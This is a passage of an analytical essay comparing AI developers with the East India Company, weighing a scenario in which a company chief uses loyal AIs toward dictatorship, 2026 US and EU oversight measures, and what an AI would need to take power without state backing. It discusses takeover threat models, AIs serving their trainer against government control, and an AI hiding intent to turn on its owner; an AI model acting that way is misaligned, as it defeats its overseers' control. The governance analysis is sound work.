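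The group's members put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator with AI's help at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that no AI takeover happens first. They put it higher if takeovers by small groups are included. The scenario assumes that developers succeed in giving AIs the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. The group admits that these two assumptions are in tension. The scenario also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and an ambitious man in charge.

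The scenario is about whether a company protected by a state could take control of that state. It doesn't test premise 5, the claim that private conquerors could keep territory without a state to support them, because OpenBrain's chief executive has a state's support throughout. He needs the president's order, the other companies' chips and a friendly election. A human holds the power at the end, so even if every step came true, it would not be an AI takeover. It could turn into one, however. The group points out that an AI loyal to the chief executive would look the same from outside as one that was using him and meant to turn on him later.

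When Britain took over from the Niger company, the company's soldiers changed employers. In the scenario, by contrast, the AIs go on serving the man who had them trained even after the government takes formal charge of them. A government that revoked a company's powers might therefore gain no control over the company's workforce.

The group thinks an alert government would find this easier to prevent than AIs developing goals of their own. It recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies and, later, tamper-proof oversight of all their staff. Its scenario therefore supports the idea that states might act too late much more than the idea that they are helpless.

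### Two lessons from the East India Company

The political scientist Allison Stanger compares AI companies with the East India Company in her 2025 essay *The AI Raj*. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarized the essay as a warning about an accelerated replay of colonization. Stanger recounts that the Company's 1600 charter allowed it to set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its business. In 1677 it gained the right to mint money for the Crown, and by 1765 it was collecting taxes from some 20 million people. She thinks the change was so gradual that few people noticed it. The blog (Roughly) Daily reprints the essay's opening in its post *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*.

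She sees the same drift, over only months, in Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Its staff began with access to federal payment systems and within weeks could reportedly alter government databases.

Her own examples suggest that private power grew through official grants. The Crown gave the Company the right to mint money, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes, and Musk's department worked on the president's authority. These examples support her warning about governments that give away their functions, but they are little evidence of what an AI could do without a government's backing.

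A year later, Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, added that the Crown eventually "stepped in" against the Company. She also described Anthropic's April 2026 decision to offer its most capable model only to about 50 vetted partners. She acknowledged that the decision may have been responsible, but objected that one firm had made such a consequential choice without answering to any public body.

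The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the East India Company, puts more weight on how the Company's rule ended. In a New York Times essay reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he writes that about 40 percent of members of Parliament owned shares in the Company and around one in 20 sat on its board. At its peak, its army was twice the size of Britain's. The Crown still took over its army and territory after the rebellion of 1857. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations," although he thinks today's governments lack the nerve to do it.

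Dalrymple is right that the East India Company's friends in Parliament and its huge army failed to save it. But the government took 85 years to take over its rule, from Parliament's resolution of 1773 until 1858, and a rebellion prompted the last step. The people of India did not regain their sovereignty. Dalrymple also notes that technology firms have no armies, though in 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in the reserve.

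### Washington and Brussels in 2026

The American government had several chances in 2026 to show how much control it wanted over AI developers. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that, Stanger reports, lets developers volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. The National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models qualify.

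At the end of September, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to internal controls and outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they have since promised to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026. They also want the independent committee that will judge their compliance to meet by 31 January 2027.

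Stanger criticized this kind of arrangement before the accord existed. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 and ultimately committed more than $200 million to it, but in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the company's speech rules without consulting the board. The companies could bypass the committee in the same way, since they signed the accord voluntarily. Britain's supervision of Rhodes's company failed for a different reason, which was that the Colonial Office had legal controls but never used them.

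The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reported its investigation the day after the companies signed the accord. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had begun the investigation that summer and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI two weeks after confirming it. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and that the agency also planned to question executives under oath. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the agents hack someone. Eight state attorneys general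 sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the same week.

These measures show that the government can reach the people who run AI companies, which is how Parliament controlled the East India Company. They do not yet give it the power to close a company. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but a state court decides whether to dissolve a company for abusing its powers.

The government also wants to protect these companies. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Ferguson is a member, and iDNES.cz describes the Force's task as keeping America ahead in superintelligence. The Justice Department announced a related task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes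 a memorandum that directs the task force to guard American leadership against foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies. The task force will also advise on laws that promote the technology "without burdensome regulation." Britain's motives on the Niger were similarly mixed.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. Withdrawing a model from a market resembles ending a chartered company's rights in a territory, but it would not switch off copies running elsewhere.

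### An AI too strong to need permission

An AI that could defeat the world's armies would not need legal permission from a state such as Ohio to hold property. Banks could not freeze what it held by force, and many human governments have won power first and gained recognition afterward. This objection is sound for an AI that already has such strength, but it assumes a lot about how the AI gained that strength and what it can do alone.

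An AI without a government's backing would have to replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let military and government leaders stage a coup without human supporters by replacing all their staff with systems loyal only to them. Those leaders would start with a state's weapons and buildings, but an AI acting alone would also need machines to run power stations and replace servers. The robots of 2026 could barely run a convenience store for a day.

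An AI that held power without a government's backing would need to keep surviving governments from destroying it. Several states have nuclear weapons, and large data centers are easy to find. The AI would have to defeat or deter all of those states, or persuade some of them to tolerate it, which would amount to informal recognition.

An AI would also have to survive the period when it was still weaker than its opponents. The AI in OpenBrain's story is superhuman by early 2028, yet it still lobbies the government for other companies' chips and submits to their audits. The man who controls it could carry out a coup only near the end of the story, and by then he sees no reason to.

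Whether governments could use their powers would depend on how long that period lasts. Parliament had decades to bring the East India Company under control. The accord's signatories gave themselves four months, from the end of September to the end of January, to convene their committee. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive goes from worrying about the government to corrupting the company's models in about a month.
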